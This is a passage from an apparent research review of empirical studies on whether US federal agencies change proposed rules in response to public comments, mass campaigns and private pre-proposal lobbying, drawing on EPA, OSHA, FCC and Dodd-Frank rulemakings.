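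Shapiro's method, like the study of letters that the SEC cited, relies on the agency's own explanation of why it made a change. He also counted each issue once, whether it concerned an ambiguous phrase or the level of a pollution limit. He left out the four rules with more than 2,500 comments because they would have taken too long to code, so his sample omits the most contested rules of the period.

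*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026, and used language models to extract and classify the agencies' replies. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Most of the other replies merely acknowledged the comment or could not be classified. Agencies therefore at least partly agreed with 36% of the comments they answered, which is close to Shapiro's result even though this collection includes thousands of minor rules.

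Most comments get no such answer, however. The researchers could link only about 18% to any reply. The figure is low partly because of mass campaigns and comments with nothing specific to answer, and the software will have missed some links. Even so, a commenter's chance of getting a concession is clearly lower than the agreement rates suggest, because those rates include only comments the agency answered.

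### Following single obligations

An issue appears in a preamble only if someone raised it. Researchers have therefore begun to follow each obligation from the draft to the final rule to find every change, including those nobody commented on.

Leahey compared 954 pairs of proposed and final rules from 2016 to 2026. About 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable wording. Roughly 13,700 disappeared, and about 2,050 reappeared in modified form. The final rules also contained about 6,700 obligations with no counterpart in the draft. Leahey concludes that agencies propose many commands and then discard or replace most of them. Only 0.6% of the surviving obligations switched between mandatory and permissive wording, for instance from "must" to "may".

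Survival rates also differed between departments, from about 57% for the Treasury to 19% for the Interior. Leahey does not claim to know why, but suggests some departments may do more of their revising before they publish a draft.

Two other teams have used similar units and reached quite different totals. Spangher and colleagues applied Leahey's instructions for extracting obligations to 6,954 dockets, the agency files that hold a proposal, its comments and the final rule. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, selected 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, deliberately favouring those that attracted a lot of attention, and found 12,243 proposed obligations in 29 of them.

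| | Leahey | Spangher and colleagues | Fan and Yao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 954 pairs, many agencies | 6,954 dockets, 44 agencies | 29 EPA rulemakings |
| How an old obligation is matched to a new one | Similar wording and sentence structure | Software finds candidates, a language model judges them | Software scores how similar two sentences are |
| Kept | 32% in recognisable wording | 49% | 48% |
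| Edited or modified | About 2,050 obligations | 8% | 50% |
| Removed | About 13,700 obligations | 43% | 2% |
| New in the final rule | About 6,700 | About 71,900 | 487 |

The three counts are fairly close on how much text survives intact but differ widely on what happens to the rest. That text is usually removed in Leahey's data but almost never in Fan and Yao's. The methods differ too much to attribute this gap to something peculiar to the EPA.

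Leahey's software tracks wording, so it counts a heavily rewritten obligation as removed. Fan and Yao, by contrast, counted an obligation as removed only if nothing in the final rule resembled it even loosely. Sentences in the same pollution rule share a lot of vocabulary, so their method could probably mistake a removed obligation for a modified version of a neighbouring one. Their results also depended heavily on whether the matching obligation had to be in the same numbered section. Requiring this raised the share of modified obligations from 27% to 62%, because the EPA often renumbers sections that it otherwise keeps.

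Similar caution applies to the counts from Spangher and colleagues, who found about 70,300 removed obligations and about 71,900 new ones. With totals this close, many of the removals and additions may be the same obligations, rewritten so thoroughly that the software did not connect them.

Matching proposals to final rules is another source of error. Agencies sometimes run several rulemakings in one docket, or finalise a proposal in instalments. If an agency adopts a third of a proposal now and leaves the rest for later, comparing the proposal with the first final rule will make the other two-thirds look deleted. Fan and Yao found mismatched documents in four of their 36 dockets. Leahey also used docket numbers to pair his rules, so some of the removals he found may be postponements.

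Software can also miss changes that matter, because a light edit in wording often changes a company's duties. Fan and Yao independently read 150 pairs of obligations, without seeing the software's classifications, and judged whether a company would have to behave differently under the final version. Among the obligations that commenters discussed most, the software had classed 58 as lightly edited. After the two researchers checked them, only 15 remained in that class, and nearly all the others had changed in substance.

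Based on these studies, agencies revise at least half of what they propose, but the share they abandon is still unknown.

### Do agencies revise what commenters wrote about?

If comments caused the revisions, most revisions should be to obligations that people commented on. Fan and Yao tested this with about 70,000 comments. They used a language model to match each comment to the obligations it addressed, and checked a sample of the matches by hand.

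Commenters in the sample addressed 684 of the 12,243 proposed obligations, or 5.6%. The EPA revised roughly 6,300. Even if it revised all 684 that commenters addressed, about 89% of the revised obligations were ones that no commenter in the sample had discussed.

Obligations that drew more comments changed more often. The EPA revised 69% of those that five or more commenters addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. But there were only 168 such obligations, so the gap amounts to about 29 extra revisions. Some of the gap may also exist because controversial rules change more throughout. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the heavily discussed ones had about one and a half times the odds of revision. The plausible range ran from slightly lower odds to almost three times higher, which is consistent with either a modest effect or none.

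Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also did not seem to affect whether the EPA revised it. The EPA revised 62% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68% of those with at least one supporter, a gap that could be due to chance. Some obligations had both and count in both figures. This is evidence against the idea that agencies tally views for and against and follow the majority. It is weaker evidence against comments having any influence, because "revised" covers changes in every direction. For example, a supporter of a reporting duty may have asked for monthly instead of quarterly reports and received them.

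A larger weakness is that Fan and Yao could analyse only some of the comments. More than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, and organisations often send their arguments that way. Fan and Yao recovered text from 1,634 attachments on the selected rules, which is a small sample. Their method could therefore miss the detailed technical submissions that are most likely to persuade an engineer, so their 5.6% figure is probably too low. A comment may also affect obligations it doesn't mention. If a company persuades the EPA to change the definition of a "small facility", the agency may have to adjust twenty provisions that use the term.

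In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), published in the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*, Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text (as recounted in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy. This explanation fits their legal duty to answer significant comments.

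Love's figure suggests that being cited does not always mean a commenter got what they asked for. But agencies did not necessarily ignore the two-thirds of cited comments that had no accompanying change, because some commenters write to defend a draft and want the text to stay the same. In the remaining third, the change may have had a cause other than the comment.

In *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns*, Prasad examined about 1,000 form-letter campaigns on 21 proposed EPA rules from 2012 to 2016. The agency reviewed and answered most of the comments, but the campaigns did not lead to substantive changes in the final rules.

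Spangher and colleagues interpret their evidence more favourably, concluding that comments substantially affect rules. They matched comments to the changed parts of final rules, then used a language model to classify whether the agency had adopted the commenter's words. By this measure, the agency had done so for 10.8% of the comments matched to modified obligations and 26% of those matched to new ones. It had adopted the substance in its own words for a further 11.8% and 32%, respectively. Human reviewers checked 70 cases and confirmed 80% of the instances of direct adoption.

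The most persuasive part of the evidence is that agencies' replies to comments match the text of the rules, so an agency's stated agreement is usually more than politeness. Agencies adopted a comment's wording 74% of the time when they said they agreed with it, and 2.6% of the time when they said they disagreed.

But their percentages cover only comments that the software had already picked out for resembling something in the final rule, so 26% is not the success rate of an ordinary comment. The percentages also measure the share of comments that were adopted, whereas Fan and Yao measured the share of the rule's changes that had a comment behind them. A moderate share of comments could be adopted while accounting for few of the rule's changes.

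### Three agencies at close range

Wagner and colleagues examined fewer rules in more depth and concluded that public participation does influence what agencies adopt. Their 125 rules date from the early 1980s to 2009 and come from three programmes: EPA rules that required manufacturers to test chemicals for toxicity, workplace standards from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and broadcasting rules from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Law students read the agencies' replies to comments and recorded whether the agency accepted or rejected each request. The researchers also wrote a dozen case studies.

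At the EPA, companies and trade associations sent 89% of the comments on the 38 test rules, and nobody opposed them. The agency still rejected 56% of comments and accepted 24%, with the rest unclear. Most of the bargaining had already taken place, because 87% of the agency's recorded contacts with outsiders fell outside the comment period. Staff may have resisted further weakening because they regarded the published proposal as a settled deal, or they may have found the objections unconvincing. When comments did lead to a change and its direction was clear, the change removed or weakened test requirements 91% of the time.

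The pattern was different for OSHA's 39 rules. Industry again sent about two-thirds of the comments, but labour groups took part in 87% of the rules. Half of the changes made the rules stricter, and 42% made them looser. On safety standards, such as those for building sites, the agency accepted nearly two comments for each one it rejected. On health standards, which deal with toxic substances, it rejected most comments. Wagner and colleagues suggest that companies and workers know more than officials about equipment and working practices, while OSHA's scientists had already formed a view of the toxicology and defended it.

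One case study comes closer to showing influence than any percentage does. OSHA had proposed letting builders attach loads such as scaffolding to a partly finished concrete structure if the project's engineer or architect approved. Expert witnesses told the agency that neither would be likely to take structural loads into account. The final rule required approval from someone qualified in structural design. In the same rulemaking, unions and employers reached a compromise on when builders must prop up a free-standing masonry wall. OSHA adopted the compromise, although it differed from both the agency's proposal and its expert witnesses' testimony.

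The wall is strong evidence because OSHA gave up a position that its own experts had supported. It also supports Golden's observation that agencies change their rules when commenters agree. If both sides want the same change, the agency has less reason to expect a lawsuit over it.

OSHA's influence figures probably overstate what written comments achieve by themselves, because the agency also held public hearings. Witnesses faced cross-examination before an administrative judge, and OSHA then took further written evidence. The hearing on concrete lasted two days, and the one on asbestos began in June 1984 and ran into July. If OSHA had only collected written comments, nobody could have questioned the witnesses, and the agency might not have learned what it did about structural loads.

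The FCC's 48 rules are the hardest to interpret because the agency often published open questions without a draft that could be compared with the final text. Of the 3,408 rules it issued between 1990 and 2007, only 390 had included the text of a proposed rule, according to a government audit that Wagner and colleagues cite. The FCC rejected a majority of comments, though by a narrower margin than the EPA did.

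Wagner and colleagues argue that influence occurs throughout the life of a rule, but they could measure its effects only at the comment stage, because that was the only stage where they had a text from before and after. They also relied on the agencies' own summaries of which comments were significant and which had succeeded. The case studies reduce that problem but don't remove it. None of the rules studied is recent.

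### How large changes and weak influence fit together

Agencies accept a third or more of the issues they discuss, yet comments account for little of the change. Both can be true because commenters write about a small part of each rule.

Suppose a proposed rule contains 200 obligations. Commenters object to 11 of them, about the share that Fan and Yao found. The agency changes 4 of these in response, roughly the success rate Shapiro found, and its staff revise another 96 for their own reasons. A researcher who starts with the objections will correctly report that commenters succeeded more than a third of the time, while one who starts with the text will correctly report that comments explain 4% of the revisions. Someone who compares only the two versions of the rule will see that half of the obligations changed and may credit the public with all of the changes.

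The numbers are invented, and the true share could be several times higher once every attachment is included. Counting obligations also doesn't measure their importance. The 4 concessions might include the emission limit that decides whether a factory stays open, while the 96 other revisions might deal with forms and definitions. Golden and West tried to judge importance and found few changes to the core of a policy. Nobody has yet combined such judgements with the large samples that software makes possible.

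Companies can have a great deal of influence on a rule that barely changes, if they settled the main points with the agency before publication. The EPA's test rules could be an example. Early settlement could also explain the Treasury's high survival rate, although Leahey's data cannot show whether it does.

### What else changes a draft

Fan and Yao suggest that White House review, technical rethinking inside the agency, legal deadlines and the threat of litigation could explain the revisions nobody had asked for. Wagner and colleagues describe a case of technical rethinking. The EPA had worked out a chemical test rule with industry, then brought in a large team of its own scientists, who decided that the requirements should be tougher. The agency strengthened the rule and rejected industry's objections to the stricter parts, so the industry comments cannot have caused that change.

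New evidence can emerge while a rule is pending. While working on its formaldehyde rule, OSHA reopened the record for a month to invite comment on new evidence about cancer in humans and new exposure data, and it received 17 responses. Commenters can help an agency interpret such evidence, but the agency might well have revised the rule even if nobody had commented.

The effect of politics is harder to isolate. The rules that Leahey and Spangher and colleagues studied span the end of the Obama administration, both Trump administrations and the Biden administration, so agencies proposed some of them, such as the 2020 offshore air-pollution rule, under one president and finished them under another. Comparing these with rules proposed and finished under the same president would be a simple way to estimate how much of the change comes from elections.

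Shapiro found that agencies agreed with commenters on 61% of issues in the three rules studied from the last weeks of the George W. Bush administration, and on 34% in the nine from the Obama years. With only three Bush-era rules, the difference could easily be an accident of selection. Commenters on the Obama-era rules also asked for stricter regulation more often, so their requests may have been harder to grant. Fan and Yao also found signs of a political effect, though they describe this as exploratory. The link between heavy commenting and revision was strongest for rules proposed between 2010 and 2015 and weakest for those finalised under Trump.

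Agencies also keep talking to outsiders after the comment period closes. The EPA met or corresponded with them at this stage in 33 of the 38 test-rule proceedings, sometimes to discuss comments they had sent. At the FCC, slightly more than half of all recorded communications came after the initial comments, partly because the agency invites participants to reply to one another. If a rule changed after a company sent a comment letter and later explained it at a meeting, the preamble would probably cite the letter, and a researcher could not tell whether the letter alone would have been enough.

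## Whose comments are followed?

Trade associations, large companies and groups with their own lawyers tend to be the most successful at getting agencies to change rules, while people who write only to support or oppose a rule rarely get a change. Researchers broadly agree on this pattern but disagree about how much of it is due to money.

### Business and wealth

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They concluded that business commenters had an important influence on final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence grew with the business share of comments.

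They found that requests from businesses predicted changes in the rules better than requests from anyone else. But this doesn't show that the requests caused the changes, because some businesses may have asked for changes that officials already intended to make. The rules dealt with transport and labour, not AI, and agencies wrote them before the federal government opened its website for comments in 2003.

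Businesses are also far more likely to comment. Rossi and Stack (2023) describe participation in rulemaking as deeply unrepresentative across many subjects, with trade groups often greatly outnumbering the campaign groups that address a proposal in detail. Carpenter and colleagues linked 52,672 comments on the Dodd-Frank rules to 5,869 organisations whose finances they could look up. The non-profits that commented had average assets of about $98 million, compared with $9 million for those that did not. Among credit unions, which are banks owned by their customers, the averages were $675 million and $183 million.

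About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of other non-profits. Wealth doesn't explain all of this difference. Among institutions with about $1 billion in assets, a commercial bank had a 29% chance of commenting and a non-profit savings association had a 12% chance. Profit-seeking firms evidently have more reason to comment, as well as more money to spend on it.

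Businesses' interests can differ, however. When Congress told the Federal Reserve to limit the fees that banks earn on debit cards, it exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets. The small banks feared that the limit would become the market price anyway, so their association asked the Fed to make card networks set separate rates for exempt banks. The Fed declined. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a few large banks may have dominated the lobbying, partly through meetings with officials.

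### Being quoted and getting the text changed

Carpenter and colleagues also found that richer banks and companies had more success with their comments. The pattern was less clear for non-profits, and those with more volunteers did no better than those with fewer. But they measured success by shared wording, counting words in the preamble as well as in the binding text.

Occupy the SEC's high-scoring comment asked regulators to treat employees' investments in certain funds as the bank's own, regardless of where the money came from. Carpenter and colleagues say the final rule covered employees exactly as the group suggested, but the rule text they reproduce counts an employee's investment only if the bank financed it. The shared phrase they highlight, which includes "regardless of the source of funds", comes from the preamble, where the regulators described the request before adopting part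 of it. The group probably did influence the rule, since the same section of the proposal had not mentioned employees, but its score includes words from the part of its request that the regulators did not adopt.

The measure can also correctly identify a commenter's influence from matching words in the preamble rather than in the binding text. The SEC proposed a rule on whistleblower rewards that barred outside auditors from claiming a reward for what they learned during certain audits. The American Bar Association, the lawyers' professional body, asked the SEC to bar company staff who assist those auditors too. The SEC repeated the request almost word for word in the preamble, then changed the binding text, in different words, to exclude employees who work mainly on compliance or internal audit.

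A change in the binding text is therefore better evidence of success than a phrase in the preamble. Love found that most citations to comments came with no such change, which is another reason for caution.

Legal arguments could distort the measure most. Each additional legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more shared words in the final rule, while ten additional technical terms were associated with about one more. Carpenter and colleagues interpret this as a reward for legal skill. But agencies accepted few of the legal objections that Shapiro studied, and they rejected the rest at unusual length, which left more room to repeat the commenter's words. Some of the extra shared words may therefore come from arguments that agencies rejected.

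### What the money buys

Carpenter and colleagues tested four explanations for why richer publicly traded companies do better than poorer ones: donations to political campaigns, spending on registered lobbyists, technical language in comments, and legal citations. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things is explained by a third. If rich companies succeed because they write more technical comments, the link between wealth and success should mostly disappear among companies whose comments are equally technical.

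They found that technical language accounted for nearly all of the link between a company's market value and its shared wording. In a separate test, legal citations accounted for a large share of the link. Donations and lobbying spending accounted for little or none of it. The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* reports that companies worth more than $10 billion used around 1,000 technical terms in a comment, while smaller companies used about 100 on average.

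This evidence is useful, but it doesn't prove that skill causes success. The analysis covers only 237 observations, and Carpenter and colleagues think the assumptions needed for a causal reading probably do not hold. They measured technical skill by counting terms from a dictionary of finance across a comment and all its attachments, so longer submissions score higher. One bank sent a four-page letter with 112 pages of attachments, and 105 of those pages were a copy of the proposed rule. The copied pages counted towards its technical score, though not towards its shared wording. Longer comments also have more phrases that could match the final rule, so length may explain part of the apparent link between skill and success.

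The result concerns only changes between the proposed and final rule, so it does not rule out that campaign donations influence rulemaking. Carpenter and colleagues warn that political spending could have large effects before a rule is proposed.

Sophisticated comments may also work because they signal a commenter's power. Carpenter and colleagues cite Acs and Coglianese (2023), who argue that businesses lobbying agencies convey their political strength as well as facts about policy. A comment full of case law gives an agency useful legal analysis, but it also shows that the company has lawyers ready to sue. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes earlier research in which well-resourced groups sent enormous comments that seemed intended to "pack the record" with material for later lawsuits. Carpenter and colleagues' data would not show whether an agency changed its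 rule because it feared a lawsuit or because the analysis was right.

### Findings that point the other way

Rashin (2020), one of Carpenter's co-authors, examined thousands of comments on SEC rules and found no apparent link between an organisation's resources and its ability to secure changes. Ban and You (2019) studied SEC rules under Dodd-Frank and found that the SEC was more likely to name organisations in the preamble if they put more resources into lobbying. Both findings could be right, because a rich organisation may find it easier to get a reply than a change. The difference might also arise because the studies covered different sets of rules.

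Dwidar and Thomas, in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, tested another supposed advantage of wealth, the ability to hire former officials as lobbyists. They studied 1,849 comments that a representative sample of 50 interest groups active in national politics sent to 86 agencies between 2000 and 2016. More than half of the groups' 749 lobbyists had previously worked for the federal government. Comments from groups that had higher revenue or employed a larger share of former officials did not have more wording in common with final rules, but longer comments did.

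Only 49 of the lobbyists had worked for a federal agency, which weakens the finding on former officials. Most of the others came from Congress or the White House and may have known little about writing regulations. Dwidar and Thomas also suggest that former officials may be most useful before the proposal appears, when they can tell a client what an agency is planning.

Dwidar and Thomas did more than Carpenter and colleagues to deal with the problem of the preamble. They removed the agency's replies to comments from 58% of the final rules and recounted the shared words. The new counts correlated at 0.98 with the old ones, so the groups that scored highest before still did. But their counts, unlike Carpenter and colleagues', include phrases that commenters quoted from the proposal and that survived into the final rule. They adjusted for these phrases in a separate step. Because the phrases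 are counted with or without the replies, they would make the two sets of counts look alike even if the replies mattered.

The results on wealth may also differ because the samples do. Carpenter and colleagues looked at financial regulation, where the largest companies are very large and the rules are unusually technical. Dwidar and Thomas covered health, the environment, transport and much else, but they studied only 50 groups and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Wealth clearly affects who comments. Its effect on success among those who do comment is plausible but less certain, and seems to depend on whether the money is spent on the comment itself.

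### Form letters and members of Congress

Ordinary people mostly take part through mass comment campaigns. Balla, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in the flood?*, studied 1,049 campaigns on 22 EPA rules. Co-author Prasad gave the main figures from an earlier version in her summary for the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Environmental groups sponsored 411 campaigns, and farming and energy interests together sponsored 186. The average campaign letter was 223 words. Half of the campaigns produced about 400 letters or fewer, but a few very large ones raised the average above 10,000.

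The EPA acknowledged campaigns about as often as individual comments from companies and organisations, roughly four times in five. But it referred to each organisation's comment 14 times on average, and to each campaign three times. On the five features of each rule that the researchers checked, requests in organisations' own comments matched the actual changes 42% of the time, compared with 26% for campaigns.

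The gap may reflect what commenters asked for rather than the EPA discounting form letters. Campaigns mostly asked for stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for lighter duties or more time, which an agency can grant with less legal risk. The 26% also doesn't prove that campaigns had any effect, because the EPA may have made those changes for other reasons.

Devin Judge-Lord, the political scientist whose dissertation includes *Policy Influence*, objects to comparing how often the EPA cites technical comments and form letters. At the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation, lawyers write the technical comments and a digital team organises the form letters, so the count compares two departments of the same organisation. Judge-Lord thinks a campaign gives officials different information, about how many people care, how strongly, and whether the dispute could spread. He found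 little evidence that campaigns directly make coalitions more successful, but stronger evidence of an indirect effect. Members of Congress were more likely to write to an agency or otherwise intervene when campaign groups had mobilised the public, and coalitions with more members of Congress on their side won more often. Agencies have good reason to listen to legislators, who control their budgets and can call their leaders to hearings.

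However, the campaigns' sponsors do not necessarily benefit. Public interest groups ran most of the campaigns, but legislators sided disproportionately with coalitions led by business, so a campaign for a stricter rule might draw in legislators who want a weaker one. The dissertation's *Conclusion* also acknowledges that a prominent issue could attract both letters and legislators without either causing the other, although campaigns are often meant to make an issue prominent.

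Campaigns sometimes succeed. In 2022 the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, decided when to pay for a new type of Alzheimer's treatment. Its draft excluded people with Down syndrome. More than 1,000 comments, over a tenth of the total, came from people who said they were relatives or carers of someone with the condition, and the agency removed the exclusion. *A review of public comments submitted to the Centers for Medicare* describes this as an apparent exception to what Balla and colleagues found. The decision concerned insurance coverage and was not a regulation, but the agency could grant the request by deleting one exclusion, which is unusual for a campaign.

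### Who speaks, and with whom

Judge-Lord has studied both whether comments about environmental justice change rules and which commenters get what they ask for. Environmental justice is the principle that poor and minority communities should not bear an unfair share of pollution. *Making Policy About Distributive Justice* (Judge-Lord, 2022) compared 13,179 pairs of draft and final rules from 40 agencies. Final rules changed to address questions of unequal burdens more often when commenters had raised them. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, a chapter of his dissertation, examined 182 rulemakings that he coded by hand. Community groups from the affected places and tribal governments were among the least likely to get what they asked for, but substantive change was more likely when public interest law organisations raised the same concerns.

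These organisations may have chosen the cases they had the best chance of winning. Still, the result fits the evidence from finance that arguments are more effective when someone with legal training makes them. An agency can also address a concern but do much less than the community wanted, for example by adding an analysis of who bears the pollution without reducing it. Judge-Lord found that agencies rarely dealt with environmental justice in ways that activists accepted.

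Commenters also had more influence when their coalition was larger and when the groups lobbying the agency agreed with one another, according to Dwidar and Thomas's summary of Nelson and Yackee (2012). Dwidar's research, first published in 2021, found that agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisations over those from coalitions dominated by business.

A mixed coalition probably has several advantages. Its members know different things, and officials will find it harder to dismiss a request as self-interest when a union and an employer both sign it. Agreement between likely opponents also reduces the chance of a lawsuit, as in OSHA's rule on masonry walls. But organisations may join forces mainly when they already have a strong case, and the coalition then gets credit for the strength of the case. Carpenter and colleagues also point out that successful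 coalitions tend to be better resourced. A small group can make up for some of its lack of money by joining a coalition, but only if a richer organisation wants the same thing.

### What a comment needs

Officials' accounts agree with much of this. The EPA tells the public that one well-supported comment may count for more than a thousand form letters. An official whom Dwidar interviewed said the most useful comments showed "high expertise" and made detailed arguments with evidence. Another said of outside groups that "they always have some information that we don't". *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health*, a guide for scientists, reports that regulators value new data, technical recommendations and a strong scientific case. Officials are not neutral on this point, but the studies of wording and length support them.

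Agencies also handle comments in a way that favors detail. EPA staff or contractors sort the comments and split them up, according to *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, a guide from EDGI, a network that monitors federal environmental information. A comment that names a provision, explains the problem and supplies replacement wording gives the responsible official something to act on, while a general plea such as "Please protect our rivers" does not.

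To have a reasonable chance of being followed, a comment should ask for a specific change that the statute allows and the public could have anticipated from the proposal, and it should give the agency a fact or an argument it did not already have. It also helps if likely opponents agree with the change. Even a comment that does all this may fail. *Response of the Environmental Protection Agency to Public Submissions* (Agri and Kleinberg, 2021) examined how the EPA treated the main arguments about its 2020 rule loosening controls on methane, and found that reasonable arguments often failed to persuade the agency. The Trump administration had set out to deregulate, and comments were unlikely to change that.

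These conditions favour the companies that a rule will regulate. They know what their equipment can do, what compliance would cost and which definitions would cause trouble, and the agency often cannot get that information elsewhere. Gehrke and Paz (2024), in *Research Recommendations for Writing Informed Public Comments*, direct other commenters mainly to data that the government has published. Commenters who rely on those data can show that the agency overlooked or misread something, but will seldom tell it a fact it could not have found.

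Incentives widen the gap, as the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action would predict. Suppose a proposed limit on a solvent would cost one manufacturer $10 million and spare two million residents $6 of harm each, or $12 million in total. A thorough comment, with laboratory tests and a lawyer's help, costs $50,000 and has a one-in-twenty chance of deciding whether the limit survives. On average, the comment is worth $500,000 to the manufacturer, ten times its cost, but only 30 cents to a single resident. The residents have more at stake as a group, but each has good reason to sign a form letter or do nothing. A campaign group could write the comment for them, but only if it could raise $50,000 from people who would benefit whether or not they paid.

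## Who has access before the draft is published, and what does it gain them?

A company with good data and good lawyers can use them before the comment period by calling the officials who are writing the rule. At that stage the officials have no published text to defend. Most of the outsiders who do this represent the businesses the rule will govern, although state governments are prominent in some fields. People with access before the draft is published get what they want more often than people without it, but nobody knows how much of the difference the access causes.

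### The channels, and what agencies must disclose

Most pre-draft access consists of phone calls, emails, letters and visits. Agencies initiate some of it, and may send companies formal requests for technical data. Trade associations often speak for companies because they can collect figures from all their members and present an industry's case in one meeting. Outsiders sometimes bring their own text, as companies have done with AI bills. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) quotes a company official interviewed by Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation. The official had led a nine-month effort to write a 300-page regulation and preamble based on the company's operating practices. The company gave it to the EPA before the agency had really begun work, and the official thought it had "a tremendous impact".

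In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington held that agencies generally do not have to put private ("ex parte") communications about a rule in a public file if they receive them before proposing it. The court said that after the proposal, officials should avoid private contacts and record any that occur. A year later, the Supreme Court told lower courts to stop adding to the procedures in the Administrative Procedure Act, so much of today's practice rests on agencies' own policies.

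The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended in 2014 that agencies not restrict private contact before a proposal, and that they be free to choose whether to disclose it. It said that after the proposal, agencies should publish each meeting's attendees, time and place, and a summary of what people said. ACUS reasoned that early conversations help agencies gather facts and build agreement, and are less likely than later ones to cause unfairness. The claim about unfairness is true if the comment period can still correct a lopsided draft. But the logical outgrowth doctrine makes large corrections risky, so an early advantage may last.

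Advisory committees and White House review leave more of a public record. An agency that sets up an advisory committee must balance the membership, announce the meetings and normally open them to the public, although it can still meet companies individually in private. A 1993 executive order requires the White House office that reviews significant rules to log its meetings with outsiders about any rule under review. Independent regulators such as the SEC were exempt from this review until February 2025.

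| Channel | Disclosure before the proposal | Disclosure after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Calls, letters and private meetings with the agency | No general duty | Agency policies often require a summary in the public file |
| Advisory committees | Notice of meetings, mostly open sessions, published papers | The same |
| Meetings with White House reviewers | Public log, once the agency has submitted its draft | Public log, once the agency has submitted the final text |
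| Registered lobbying | Quarterly reports that name the agency and the subject, but not the officials or the message | The same |

Some agencies disclose more than they have to. After the Dodd-Frank Act passed in 2010, the Treasury and several financial regulators published logs of their meetings about it. Regulators, lobbyists and consumer groups could not recall agencies doing so before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial reform law offers look at lobbyists' efforts to shape it*. The logs varied in detail. The Federal Reserve recorded that at a January 2012 meeting, bankers' representatives said some small banks were surprised that a rule might cover them. An October 2012 entry in the derivatives regulator's log, *XXVIII. Volcker Rule*, gives a time, the name Barclays and the subject heading, so readers cannot tell from it what Barclays wanted.

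### Who officials hear from

The EPA chose to record many of its early contacts while writing limits on toxic air pollution from factories. Wagner, Barnes and Peters counted them for 90 of these rules, issued between 1994 and 2009. Before each proposal, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with the agency and 86 exchanges that arose from formal data requests. State regulators averaged nine informal contacts, and public interest groups averaged 0.7.

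The imbalance was smaller in the comment period, when industry sent an average of 35 comments per rule and public interest groups sent 2.4. That is roughly fifteen to one, compared with 120 to one for informal contacts before the proposal. The EPA had no duty to log the early contacts, so those counts are incomplete, but former staff told the researchers that the agency had not favoured one kind of contact over another in its logs.

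Environmental groups had other ways to take part. The EPA issued about 73% of the rules under court orders, almost certainly because these groups had sued it for missing deadlines set by Congress. The lawsuits got rules written, but Wagner, Barnes and Peters suspect that the lawsuits also made the agency more dependent on industry, since officials facing deadlines need data quickly.

The imbalance was similar for the Volcker rule, which was famous, so obscurity doesn't seem to explain it, even though major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 rules. The Volcker rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, restricts banks from trading for their own profit and from investing in hedge funds. In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, Krawiec (2013) used the new meeting logs to count contacts in the fifteen months between the Act and the proposed rule. Financial companies, their trade associations and their law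 firms accounted for 93.1% of the contacts. Campaign groups, unions, researchers, the two senators who had sponsored the rule and Paul Volcker himself together accounted for the other 6.9%, or 31 contacts, compared with 27 for JPMorgan Chase alone.

Krawiec counts each organisation at a meeting as a separate contact, so four unions that attended one SEC meeting appear as four contacts. This inflates the totals for both sides. Nearly all the unions' and campaign groups' contacts were group meetings, while the chief executive of Goldman Sachs met the SEC's chair and two of her senior officials with no other company present. The imbalance in access lasted until the final rule. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Who met most with regulators to try to shape the Volcker Rule* (2013), 18 of the 20 organisations with the most meetings were financial companies, their law firms or their trade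 association.

A council of financial regulators also asked the public for views on the Volcker rule before anyone had proposed a text. It received about 8,000 letters, around 91% of which were versions of one form letter. The letters that individuals wrote themselves averaged 86 words, while SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, sent 19,500 words on how to interpret the law. The open invitation before the draft therefore produced much the same pattern as the comment period does, with short letters from the public and detailed legal argument from industry.

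Hedge funds compete with banks, but they asked for a narrow rule on banks because banks invest in hedge funds. Regulators therefore heard few competing accounts from within the industry. More such accounts might have made up for the shortage of campaigners.

Business does not dominate early access at every agency. Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, surveyed people who had commented early on 19 rules at seven transport agencies, and nearly 40% of them had also spoken privately to officials. Government bodies, mostly state transport departments, made 39% of these contacts. Businesses made 31%, as did everyone else combined, including campaign groups, unions and academics. Of the three groups, government bodies thought their contacts had the most effect, and businesses thought theirs had the least. State officials build and run much of the transport system, so they are probably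 as useful to a federal road agency as factory owners are to the EPA.

### What private contact goes with

To find out whether private contact changes a proposal, a researcher needs a text from before the proposal. Yackee therefore chose rules that began with an advance notice, a public document in which an agency outlines what it is considering and asks questions. The agency then either proposed a rule or announced that it was giving up. Coders judged whether this step called for more regulation than the advance notice, less, or about the same, then checked whether the direction matched what each commenter had wanted.

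The estimated chance of a match was 58% for a commenter with no private contact and 82% for one who had spoken to officials. The gap remained after Yackee accounted for other tactics, such as going through Congress or the courts, and for how influential people thought their written comments had been. People with private contacts were also much more likely to have given officials data, studies or suggested wording.

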